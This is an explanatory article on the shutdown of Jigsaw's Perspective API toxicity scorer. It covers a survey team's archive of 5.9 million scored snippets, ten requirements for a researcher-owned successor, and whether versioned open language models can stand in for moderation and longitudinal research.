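Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, which have reduced demand for a standalone toxicity tool, and to Jigsaw's wish to work on new challenges. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service. At the free limit of one request a second, scoring a million texts takes nearly 12 days, so researchers with large collections had to plan ahead.

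To preserve some of Perspective API's output, the survey team used it to score 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. Two of the 77 are duplicates of others on the list. The release covers the 2017 Davidson tweets, HatEval, HateCheck and HateDay, among others, and about a third of it comes from a single collection of news comments. Each snippet has an identifier and six scores, but users have to get the text from the original dataset.

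A researcher can run a new detector on the texts in this archive and see where its results differ from Perspective's. The archive can't provide a score for a new post or a new model's output, and it can't recover the older versions of Perspective used for most published results. Someone could train a model on the archived scores to imitate Perspective, but the model would also learn Perspective's biases.

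The survey team also set out ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would own:

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every version a number that papers can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops working |
| Context | Accept information about the speaker, the target and earlier posts |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
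| Languages | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open and separate from the models it grades |
| Transparency | Open the model, data and labelling rules to inspection |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and record disagreement |
| Accountability | Let outsiders audit the tool, and publish the fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that one funder can't end the service |

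The first two are easy to meet and would have prevented much of the confusion that Pozzobon and colleagues found. Others are harder to meet. Taking context into account requires personal data about speakers and their targets, and publishing details about annotators could expose them. The team didn't estimate the cost, and they know of no lasting source of funding for work like this. There is a precedent for a handover, though. In 2022 Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

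### Are general language models enough?

For moderation, Jigsaw's case is fairly strong. Current language models do much better on HateCheck than Perspective did in 2021, and a site can give them its own rules instead of accepting Jigsaw's definition. Discourse, which makes forum software, already tells users to replace Perspective with a language-model feature that each community can adapt.

Price is the main drawback. Labeling Perspective's 500 million daily requests with GPT-5 mini would cost up to about $470,000 a day at the rate Becker and colleagues budgeted. Small models are cheaper, and no single site has to pay for all that traffic, but volunteers who run a forum may miss a free service.

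Researchers, by contrast, often need a scorer that doesn't change. Someone studying whether political debate has become more toxic since 2018 needs to score every year the same way, even if a better scorer comes out halfway through. Commercial language models are no more stable than Perspective was, since companies update and retire them. They also add a source of variation, because two teams can use the same model with different prompts. The survey describes a similar problem with OpenAI's moderation service, where the name "latest" can refer to a different model from one month to the next.

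However, a language model could also serve as a fixed instrument. Researchers could choose one with downloadable weights, publish the exact prompt and settings, and use the same version throughout a study. The survey team recommend open models with clear version numbers until Perspective API has a proper successor, and human labels for new evaluations where possible. Keeping one version would prevent silent changes with little effort, but it wouldn't make the scores correct. Researchers would still have to check them against human judgements in each language and repeat the check as the language changes.
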